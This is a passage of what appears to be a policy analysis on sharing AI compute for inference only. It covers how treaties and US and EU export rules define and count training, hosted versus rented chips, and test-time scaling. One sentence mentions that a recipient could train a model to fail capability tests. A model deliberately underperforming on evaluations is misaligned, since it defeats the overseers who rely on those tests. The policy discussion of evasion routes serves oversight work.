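Attestation and recomputation are the best defense against rollouts and forward-only methods, because both kinds of training require weights that keep changing.

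### Why a fixed model stops rollouts but not synthetic data

If the chips accept only approved weights, every update in a reinforcement-learning run needs a new approval. Fanucci and El Hassani's run updated the weights 158 times in 11 days. Even if the generating machines had used only every eighth version, the recipient would have needed about 20 approvals. A government service, by comparison, might change its models once a month. The supplier could therefore limit how often the weights change, without judging the purpose of each request or deciding whether rollouts count as training.

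Keeping a model fixed for a month is a strong reply to the 80% example, because the model would fall behind by far more than the few updates that researchers have found harmless. Honest recipients would sometimes have to wait for corrections to their models, but most public services could accept that more easily than a cap that slows their traffic or a chip that never changes.

Generating synthetic data does not require frequent updates to the model that writes it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from its own recent attempts, whereas a good solution to a math problem remains useful for training for years, no matter which model wrote it. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model learned from a different model with fixed weights. A recipient could generate training data this way with an approved model on approved software, and every attestation and rerun would correctly show that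 the chips had done only the declared inference.

The recipient would still need its own chips for the training, though possibly very few. The supplier could try to identify such use by reading the model's outputs, but that would expose all of them, including medical records and state secrets. It would also often be inconclusive, since a million worked math solutions could be meant for training or for the country's schools.

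## What an agreement would have to prohibit

A recipient that uses an approved model to write training data for its own chips would pass both attestation and reruns. Whether it has broken the agreement depends on how the agreement defines training. A drafter can do this in four ways:

- by operation: any change to a model's weights
- by scale: any training that takes more than a set number of operations (FLOP)
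- by purpose: any work done to produce a new model
- by result: any training that produces a model above a certain capability

### Seven cases

The table shows whether each definition would prohibit seven things a recipient might do.

| Case | Operation | Scale | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | If large | Yes | If the model is capable enough |
| Local-language fine-tuning | Yes | Rarely | If a fine-tuned model counts as new | If the model was already near the limit |
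| Small adapters | If added weights count | No | As for fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning |
| Rollouts | No | Depends on the counting rule | Yes | Depends on the model they train |
| Synthetic data | No | Depends on the counting rule | If meant for training | Depends on the model it trains |
| Research experiments | If they change weights | Rarely | If aimed at a new model | Rarely |
| A system that learns during use | If it changes weights | If the updates add up | Unclear | Only after repeated tests |

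A ban on weight updates is the easiest to write, but it would apply equally to a ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own letters and a company that pretrains a frontier model. It would also have to cover added weights, because a recipient could otherwise argue that training an adapter is allowed, since the original weights don't change. The ban would not cover generating rollouts or synthetic data, because the model stays fixed during generation. It would cover the training that follows only if it also applied to the recipient's own chips.

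A limit on the size of a training run separates the ministry from the frontier company, but it misses work done in small pieces. A thousand experiments of 10^21 operations each would use 10^24 in total, and could teach the recipient how to train a better model with less compute. Systems that learn during use raise a similar problem. If a translation service updates Llama 3 70B every night with a billion tokens of corrected text, each update takes only 4.2 × 10^20 operations, but the total passes 10^23 after about eight months. The drafter has to decide whether successive updates to one model count as a single run. A service that only saves notes for the model to read later changes no weights and fits better under inference.

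Purpose is the only one of the four that covers synthetic data directly, but a purpose can change after the work is finished. For example, a ministry could store a year of ordinary answers and then decide to train a model on them.

A limit on capability would be closest to what the supplier cares about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training this way, but write that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A violation would become apparent only once the model existed. A recipient that fine-tuned a strong model from the supplier might also start above the limit, so the limit would have to apply to the improvement instead.

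### The draft treaty's thresholds

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 defines prohibited training by both the type of computation and its scale. Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters using gradients or "other search/learning methods". This definition covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and methods that need no backward pass, such as evolution strategies.

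Article IV then limits training runs by size. States may allow runs below 10^22 operations without telling anyone. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a state must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty bans all runs above 10^24 operations.

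For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10^23. Scher and colleagues chose this lower limit because the weights of many strong models are already public. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can try to prevent large modifications. The treaty's technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24.

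Developers can't get under a limit by using less precise numbers, because the treaty counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100s stay outside monitored facilities, partly because they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would reach the lower limit of 10^23 in 73 days, so somebody could break the ban on further training using chips that nobody monitors.

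Article VII permits inference with existing models as long as inspectors can verify how the chips are used. If they can't, the owner has to switch the chips off. The technical body may also limit the chips' speed, number formats and connections. These rules don't stop a recipient from running a stronger model that somebody else trained. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists this among the dangers posed by states outside the agreement.

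Article VIII restricts some research regardless of how much compute it uses, including research on better methods for training general-purpose AI and for training across many sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. An export-control agreement would probably not go this far, because the supplier would be banning research that its own companies continue to do.

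### American and European rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) bases its restrictions on what a model will be used for. It covers advanced chips used to train AI models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company may need a license if it knows that such a model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The requirement may apply to exporting chips to a cloud provider, changing the use of chips already abroad, and, for Americans, supporting the training in other ways. Companies may not deliberately avoid finding out how the model will be used.

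The statement sets no FLOP threshold and does not mention inference. A footnote defines training as feeding a model "large quantities of data" while optimization algorithms improve its performance. That clearly includes pretraining, but the footnote doesn't say how much data is "large", so it may not include training a small adapter, which might need only a few thousand examples.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, contains the same definition. Its control on model weights required a company to get a license to export a finished model's unpublished weights if training had taken at least 10^26 operations, but it did not restrict training itself.

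The rule exempted models built on open ones unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also describes the 25% as a share of total training operations. This exemption mattered only for open models that had taken more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train. A developer starting from a smaller model needed more than 2.5 × 10^25 further operations to reach the 10^26 total.

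The control on model weights had little practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and repealed most of it, including that control, in November 2026. The new rule limits remote access by the amount of compute supplied, so it does not have to define training.

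The European Union uses a compute threshold to decide who is legally responsible for a modified model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. A third of the original compute is a quarter of the new total, so the European test is equivalent to the American 25% test.

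Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. The table shows how much further training would bring it under each rule.

| Rule | Consequence | Further operations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Ban | 10^23 | 240 billion |
| EU guidelines | Duties of a provider | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| AI Diffusion Rule (repealed) | License to export the weights | 9.4 × 10^25 | 220 trillion |
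| May 2025 policy statement | Possible license for chips or support | No figure | No figure |

The figures differ almost a thousandfold because the rules have different aims. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens of local-language text would take 4.2 × 10^21 operations, which is below all of the figures, and it wouldn't even need approval under the treaty.

### Counting rollouts and generated data

The articles of the draft treaty that define and limit training leave unclear whether rollouts count toward the total. The treaty lists reinforcement learning as a covered method, so a strict reader would count rollouts as part of that process. A recipient could argue that the machines generating them aren't optimizing anything.

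Suppose a recipient trains Llama 3 70B by reinforcement learning. The model generates 500 billion tokens while attempting the training tasks, and the recipient trains it on 100 billion of them and discards the rest. Generating a token takes 1.4 × 10^11 operations, and training on one takes 4.2 × 10^11.

| What counts | Total operations | Limit of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 4.2 × 10^22 | Not reached |
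| Training and the rollouts it used | 5.6 × 10^22 | Not reached |
| Training and all rollouts | 1.12 × 10^23 | Exceeded |

The recipient gets the same model in all three cases. The full count seems the most sensible, because the trainer can't select the useful attempts until the model has generated them all. It penalizes a developer whose extra attempts bring no benefit, but so does any limit based on operations. A more serious problem is that a recipient could generate the attempts on the supplier's chips and declare them as ordinary use.

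The AI Diffusion Rule generally excluded the work of collecting and curating data from its count of training operations. But if more than 10% of all training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations that generated that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. The rule treated different versions of a model as one, so it would probably have covered rollouts.

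The 10% condition left a large gap. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training, a developer could hold training on rollouts to just below 10% of the total and leave out generation equal to more than 40% of the total.

The condition also failed to cover the use of a small amount of compute to imitate a strong model. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model on examples prepared with R1, which took far less than 1% of the operations already used to train the Qwen model. Neither generating the examples nor training R1 would have counted, even if R1 had been secret. A supplier that lets a recipient run an unpublished model should therefore apply the 10% test to the further training alone. In the DeepSeek case, if R1 had been secret, this would have added about 4 × 10^24 operations and put the fine-tuning far over the treaty's limit. But a hospital that fine-tuned a model on answers from the supplier's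 model would also exceed the limit, so the agreement would need an exception for small, specialized models.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, then in three years a training run of 10^24 operations will produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train today, more than GPT-4 took. To keep the same capabilities out of reach as today, the drafter would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations and reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to less than one.

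Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone reduced the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2. Cheaper chips don't change a limit counted in operations, but they let more people afford to exceed it.

The treaty's restrictions on research are partly meant to slow this drift. Its technical body can also change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would be the Council's first members, each with a veto, so either could restore the old threshold by vetoing the change.

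If a supplier only wants to stay ahead, a fixed limit can become stricter than necessary over time. If the largest training runs keep growing at the rate Belfield's figures imply, a limit set at 10% of the largest run would be only 0.2% of the largest run three years later. The recipient would have good reason to ask for a higher limit, and the supplier could agree without losing its lead.

The AI Diffusion Rule contained a limit that could rise in this way. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model, and the Bureau specified that better algorithms should not lower this figure. A supplier could similarly set the limit at, say, 1% of its largest training run and update it every year. The recipient would then have to trust the supplier's account of its own training.

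### Which definitions monitoring could check

Allowing only a list of approved, fixed weights is almost the same as banning weight updates, because any unapproved change to the weights is a violation. Until attestation can withstand attacks by a state, the supplier would have to check compliance mainly by rerunning computations and sending inspectors.

Scale is harder to check because the limit applies to each training run, while monitors observe chips. If 1,000 H100s train for three days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they perform about 10^23 operations. That could be one prohibited run or ten permitted ones. To tell which, inspectors would have to see the code and the resulting weights, which is why the draft treaty requires access to both. Without this access, a supplier can rule out a large run only if the chips could not have completed one.

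Sensors cannot detect the purpose of a computation, so inspectors enforcing a ban based on purpose would need documents, interviews and whistleblowers. They would learn most about projects with many employees. The supplier could instead restrict something it can observe, such as how often the weights change, but this would not stop the customer from using inference to generate synthetic training data.

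Inspectors can test a model's capabilities only if the recipient hands it over, and the recipient could hand over a weaker version or train the model to fail the tests. Capability tests are therefore more useful as an addition to a limit on scale. Under the draft treaty, the technical body can request copies of a model during an approved run and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

### A broad ban or a narrow one

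An agreement could prohibit all weight updates except those on a list of exceptions, or it could prohibit only large training runs and require reports on smaller ones. The draft treaty is closer to the second approach, although it requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, which works like a broad ban with exceptions.

The main argument for a broad ban is that it is easier to enforce. Any unapproved weight update is a violation, so once inspectors confirm one, they don't need to measure the training run or decide which rollouts belong to it. The recipient gains nothing by splitting a large run into small ones. The ban also covers new training methods from the start, whereas under a narrow ban each could require a new counting rule.

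Most of the burden of a broad ban would fall on the recipient, because every hospital that wanted to adapt a model would need a foreign government's permission. The ban would also turn minor work into violations. If a technician fine-tuned a small model without asking, the supplier would have to either ignore the breach or punish harmless work. These restrictions would give the recipient a stronger reason to buy unmonitored chips elsewhere.

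A narrow ban avoids most of these disputes, and more states would probably accept it. The reports it requires also help the supplier see how capable small runs are becoming and when a threshold needs to change. But the supplier has to trust those reports or inspect the work behind them. It also has to accept that a small run can matter a great deal when it starts from a strong model.

A supplier could apply the two bans to different chips. It could prohibit every weight update on the chips it provides for inference and let the recipient train on a separate, registered cluster of 16 H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, this cluster could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, enough to fine-tune Llama 3 70B on more than a trillion tokens. The cluster's size would limit training without anyone having to decide where one run ends and the next begins. But the recipient could use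 this cluster to repeat DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the Qwen model in less than three days, with examples generated legally on the inference chips.

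## Hosted model services, rented servers and allocated chips

A supplier that keeps the chips in its own data centers needs far fewer of the safeguards described so far. Suppliers can offer anything from a model's answers over the internet to the hardware itself. Each step toward supplying hardware gives the recipient more freedom and makes a ban on training harder to enforce. The US export rule of November 2026 regulates remote chip rental, which falls in the middle of this range.

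### Five forms of access

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who can start a training job | What the supplier sees | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Supplier | Supplier | Prompts and answers | Supplier closes the account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Usually the supplier, including the tuned copy | Recipient, within the supplier's limits | Also the training examples | The same, and the recipient loses its tuned model |
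| Rented virtual machines | Recipient | Recipient | Chip use, power and network traffic | Supplier stops the machines; recipient keeps any copies of its weights |
| Dedicated cluster run by the supplier | Either | Whoever controls the scheduler | The same, for the whole cluster | Supplier shuts it down, if it still controls the building |
| Delivered chips | Recipient | Recipient | What the recipient or the hardware reports | Supplier stops repairs and new deliveries; the chips keep working unless they have a lock |

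Most people know hosted models from chatbots. The recipient's software accesses the model through an interface, and the recipient usually pays by the token.

In hosted fine-tuning, the recipient uploads examples and the supplier's software trains on them. Because the supplier runs the job, it can count the operations exactly, add up successive jobs on the same model, and refuse any that would exceed an agreed total. Tuning Llama 3 70B on 100 million tokens of a ministry's letters would take 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or about two hours on two servers with eight H100s each. Some commercial services give customers much more control. Tinker, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets customers write their own training procedure, including reinforcement learning, and download the resulting adapters. A supplier that wanted to permit only small adjustments would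 have to give customers less control than Tinker does.

A virtual machine is a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The recipient can install any software and weights on it, and can start training unless the supplier has limited the hardware or notices in time.

With a dedicated cluster, the supplier or one of its companies runs a group of servers for a single customer. If the supplier's staff control the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the servers, they can insist on approving each new program before it runs. A government could seize a cluster on its own territory. Ten thousand H100s would need only about 18 days to repeat the training run of Llama 3 70B, so the supplier would have to lock the chips quickly after a seizure.

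Chips that the recipient owns are the hardest to take back. Earlier in 2026, the US Commerce Department said it would enforce license requirements for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. But according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, or anyone to stop servicing them. The January 2026 policy for H200-class chips sets conditions that must be met before delivery (Federal Register, 2026). It limits shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped for use in the United States, and it requires the buyer to screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

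### Why a hosted model prevents training on the shared chips

The supplier of a hosted service chooses which program the chips run. The recipient's prompts enter the forward pass as data, and if the serving software has no backward pass, no prompt can make it run one. The recipient also can't load its own weights, so it can't use the chips to generate rollouts from a model it is training elsewhere. It would have to break into the supplier's systems to train on the shared chips.

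The supplier therefore doesn't need slow chips, capped networks or power monitors. It also doesn't need attestation or recomputation, because it chose the software and the weights itself.

The recipient can still train other models on the hosted model's answers. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day would need about an hour to generate the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its Qwen model, if they averaged 5,000 tokens. A quota small enough to prevent this would be too small for a national service. The supplier could make imitation harder by withholding the probabilities the model assigns to each token. It could also look for customers that collect answers on a large scale, if the recipient let it read the traffic.

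### Raw compute in the supplier's building

A supplier that rents out virtual machines or whole servers again faces all the problems of separating training from inference, but it is much better placed to solve them than if it had delivered the chips. It can read the telemetry from its own equipment and cap traffic between pods in its own switches. Attestation only has to withstand remote attacks by a customer, rather than physical attacks by a state that has the chips in a laboratory.

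Providers could sort customers' workloads using billing and performance records, as Heim and colleagues proposed. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) describes a proposed US rule that would have required American cloud companies to determine whether foreign customers were using US data centers to train AI models. The rule would also have required companies to verify foreign customers' identities. Any limit per customer needs this check, because a developer could otherwise divide a large order among several accounts.

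If a supplier shares compute only through the cloud, it matters a great deal whether it allocates tokens or chip-hours. A recipient can use tokens from named models only for inference, but it can use chip-hours for anything and may be able to save them up. A year's use of 757 H100s comes to 6.6 million chip-hours, which the recipient could use up in four weeks on 10,000 H100s. An agreement that allocates chip-hours should therefore also cap the number of chips in use at once.

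### What recipients dislike about it

The most serious objection is that recipients would depend on the provider. In July 2025 Microsoft cut the Indian refiner Nayara Energy off from email and other services for several days after the European Union sanctioned the company. A hospital system that lost its AI models in the same way might have nothing to replace them with. Long notice periods would help, as would a small stock of chips in the recipient's country that could run an open model in an emergency.

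Recipients also worry about confidentiality, since a hosted service normally handles prompts in readable form. Confidential computing could hide them from the supplier. The supplier of a hosted model would lose little control, because the approved software still can't train, but the supplier could no longer look for large-scale copying of answers. On rented machines, the same technology would hide the workload that the supplier wants to check.

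The recipient also loses some choice, because the supplier decides which models to offer, when to retire them and which requests they refuse. A government that wants a model in a minority language may have to wait until the supplier finds it worthwhile to offer one, unless the service includes fine-tuning.

### The November 2026 rule

For years, US export controls restricted chips but left a large gap for services. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not subject to its export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in another country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of export controls, Jimmy Goodrich describes a Chinese company that operates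 a data center just across the border from Singapore, next door to one that houses a large Nvidia cluster.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Since November 19, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12,000,000 TPP.

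The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027 or face restrictions on future exports. The Bureau will judge applications case by case. A separate part of the rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that part if the exporter files reports.

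According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold just by dividing one system among several buildings.

The rule does not distinguish between training and inference. The aim stated in its summary is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, but its explanation of the controls refers to compute for "training or running" them. Whether a data center needs a license depends on how much compute it provides and where its customers are headquartered. The summary exempts only one use, commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users of online shops and social media. So a Chinese company that serves a chatbot from abroad needs the same license as one that pretrains a model there. The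 Bureau could still distinguish between the two in individual cases, for instance by licensing a data center on the condition that it only runs fixed models.

It is less clear whether the rule covers hosted models. Its explanation covers providing "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power "to or for" a Chinese company. A company that sends prompts to a hosted model controls no chips, which suggests that it has no access to computing power in the ordinary sense. Wiley's account of the older policy supports this reading, because the Bureau did not consider foreigners' use of software on an American server an export if they couldn't download it. But the chips do work "for" the customer, and "indirect" is a broad word. American AI companies with large Chinese customers would be wise to ask the Bureau about this before the comment period ends in January 2027.

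### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can provide 757 of them to Chinese companies without a license:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would perform

757 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations a year.

This is enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months, or Llama 3 70B's in eight. With 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would come close to GPT-4's total training compute within a year. At 16 bits, they would take seven years to match the estimate for GPT-5. A single site under the threshold is therefore far from being able to pretrain a frontier model, but it can still do plenty of fine-tuning and research.

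The same TPP allows less training with newer chips. The threshold permits only about 214 of Nvidia's B300s, because their TPP reflects very fast 4-bit arithmetic. They would do about 6 × 10^24 16-bit operations a year, roughly a third less than the H100s. The H20 seems to fall outside the control altogether, since its performance is just below the minimum for the covered chip categories. If so, the rule lets Chinese companies rent large numbers of H20s, which come closest to being inference chips, though other US controls apply to shipping them to China.

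The same threshold is quite restrictive for inference. A server with eight H100s was estimated earlier to generate about 9,000 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B. At that speed, 757 chips could generate about 73 billion tokens a day if the servers were always full, enough to supply 7 million people with 10,000 tokens each. A large Chinese consumer service would need many times more. But even if the rule covers hosted models, Chinese customers would have to use a supplier's hosted model on a huge scale before the supplier needed a license.

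### Training at home and running models abroad

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an early reaction from a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of counting linked sites key issues for industry comments, and calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-center deals contestable.

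Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, cite reports that data centers with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put related loans on hold. They also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. This may be because the new control applies to exporting or transferring chips, and these chips never leave the country. A supplier worried about training has less reason for concern about these data centers than about ones in Malaysia, because US authorities can inspect or close them far more easily.

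Chinese labs may also move training to China and run their finished models overseas, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same SemiAnalysis article on the news site AIAIAI.FYI. They would not lack chips at home, since Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

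The rule gives no preference to inference, but the way it counts computing power may favor inference in practice. Copies of a model that serve different users don't have to exchange data, so a company could rent just under 12 million TPP at each of many separate sites. Fourteen such sites could supply 100 million people with 10,000 tokens each per day. The company couldn't move users from a busy site to a quiet one, because balancing workloads between sites is part of what makes them count as linked.

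Ordinary training across 14 sites would require links that would be hard for the operators to miss. Low-communication training would be easier to hide, because each operator would see only its own site exchanging moderate amounts of data with the internet. Together the sites could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year, twice the estimate for GPT-5, before allowing for any loss of efficiency. Under the rule, the sites would probably count as linked if the Bureau knew how they were being used. To find out, the Bureau would need operators to compare their customers and traffic.

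A Chinese developer could also generate rollouts abroad and update the weights at home, which could let it do reinforcement-learning runs several times as large on its own chips. A move toward running models abroad could therefore reduce the supplier's lead in training.

### The quantity caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The repealed AI Diffusion Rule instead rationed the chips themselves. It sorted countries into three tiers, which SemiAnalysis lists as the United States and 18 close allies, 23 arms-embargoed countries plus Macau, and everyone else. Allies could buy almost freely, embargoed countries could buy hardly any, and the rule capped sales to the rest, which included the Gulf states, India and most of Latin America.

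The last column assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 threshold for remote access, per site or group of linked sites | 12 million | 757 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Diffusion Rule, each middle-tier country for 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
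| Diffusion Rule, an approved company in one such country by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 4.0 × 10^27 |

The national cap covered only some of the chips in a country. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, chips shipped under ordinary licenses counted against the host country's allocation, but a company with national approval received its own allocation. Chips for companies with universal approval, mainly the big American cloud providers, did not count against the country's allocation either. Those companies instead had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. The rule thus encouraged middle-tier countries to get their compute from American cloud companies.

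It also tried to stop allies from passing compute on. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, some buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not transfer chips outside those countries, including by renting out access to them. Above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the Bureau had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

These caps would have done little to restrict a country to inference. A government that gathered its whole allocation in one place could have completed a training run of GPT-5's estimated size in about 39 days. A cap low enough to prevent that would have left many countries short of compute for their own services, as the example of 7 million users suggests. The Diffusion Rule's caps are better understood as an attempt to keep other countries' share of the world's compute small.

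### American chips in the Gulf

Two arrangements in the Gulf show how much depends on who operates the chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not under a US arms embargo, so the 12 million TPP threshold doesn't limit their own use, but exporting American chips to either country still requires a license.

In the Emirates, Microsoft owns and operates chips in its own data centers. It reported in November 2025 that it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s and had licenses for another 60,400. Measured by TPP, the total equals about 26,000 H100s, or 34 times the threshold for Chinese customers. Microsoft said it was using the chips already there to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. This is close to inference-only sharing, but the hardware doesn't enforce the limit, and Microsoft could choose to offer other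 services.

Later that month the Commerce Department approved sales to two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each may buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it meets security and reporting conditions. At 40% of peak speed, 35,000 of these chips could do about 1.1 × 10^27 16-bit operations a year. At that rate, they would match the estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about three weeks. Both companies develop their own Arabic language models, so they have a reason to use some of the chips for training.

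## Whether the capability gap survives more compute at run time

Even if the limits keep the recipient from ever training a model on the shared chips, the supplier could lose part of its lead. Current models do better on many hard tasks when they use more compute per task, an effect called test-time scaling. A recipient with plenty of inference compute might therefore use a weaker model to get results the supplier expected only from a stronger one.

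### A gap in use and a gap in building

The supplier's lead has two parts. The use gap is the difference in what each side can do with AI, such as how many flaws its agents can find per week in the software that runs its power grid. This gap depends on how good each side's models are and how many copies it can run. The building gap is the difference in the models each side could develop, which depends on training chips, data and know-how.

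Inference-only sharing is meant to narrow only the use gap. Test-time scaling could narrow that gap further than the supplier intended. It could also affect the building gap, because developing AI is a hard task that models can help with.

### How a model with fixed weights gets better results

The simplest way to use extra compute is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries another approach if one fails. An agent can also run programs, read the error messages and correct its work. When the record of this work grows too long for the model to read at once, software replaces the older part with a summary, so one agent can work through tens of millions of tokens.

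Another way is to make many attempts and select the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts never help. Someone or something also has to recognize the right answer. A test program can do this for software, but there is no such test for a legal opinion.

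Several agents can also divide up a job and check one another's work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a simple model in which doubling inference compute doubles both the number of copies running and their total output. That assumption is reasonable for answering letters, but less so for a proof in which each step depends on the last. The measurements below cover single agents, so they provide little evidence of how much teamwork adds.

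The gain from more compute at run time can be very large in a favorable case. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It was rated 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it chose moves without searching. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

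In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far developers could substitute training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can cut one kind of compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Villalobos and Atkinson expected much larger trades on the few tasks where a computer can check the answer with little computation. On those tasks, developers might use a thousandth of the training compute and up to a million times more inference compute.

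Later experiments supported the idea within limits. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that a small model with extra run-time compute could beat one 14 times larger when both used the same number of operations, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters and a well-chosen search method outperformed one with 405 billion on a set of math problems.

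A simple formula describes the exchange. If two models reach the same score, then roughly

T₁ ÷ T₂ = (C₂ ÷ C₁)^r,

where C is the compute used to train each model, T is the number of tokens it uses at run time, and r is the exchange rate. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, provides figures for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens in total, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. A tenth of the training compute therefore cost 14 times as many tokens, which makes r about 1.16. (Ruiloba Portilla puts the cost at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match those token counts.)

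Using 14 times as many tokens would probably take less than 14 times as many operations, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and needs fewer operations per token. Under the standard rule for training efficiently, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. The weaker model would then be about a third the size of the stronger one, and 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations.

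This exchange rate is rough because Ruiloba Portilla compared different models that used different numbers of tokens, instead of giving the same model different token budgets, and had to estimate training compute for most closed models. The formula also holds only over a limited range, because a model stops improving beyond some number of tokens.

### How far the gains continue

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave the same models different compute budgets. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. Each model had ten runs at each task and could submit any number of answers. In half of the runs, it was told whether each answer was right.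 The table compares evaluators' typical budgets with the much larger ones in the study.

| Tasks | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
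| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

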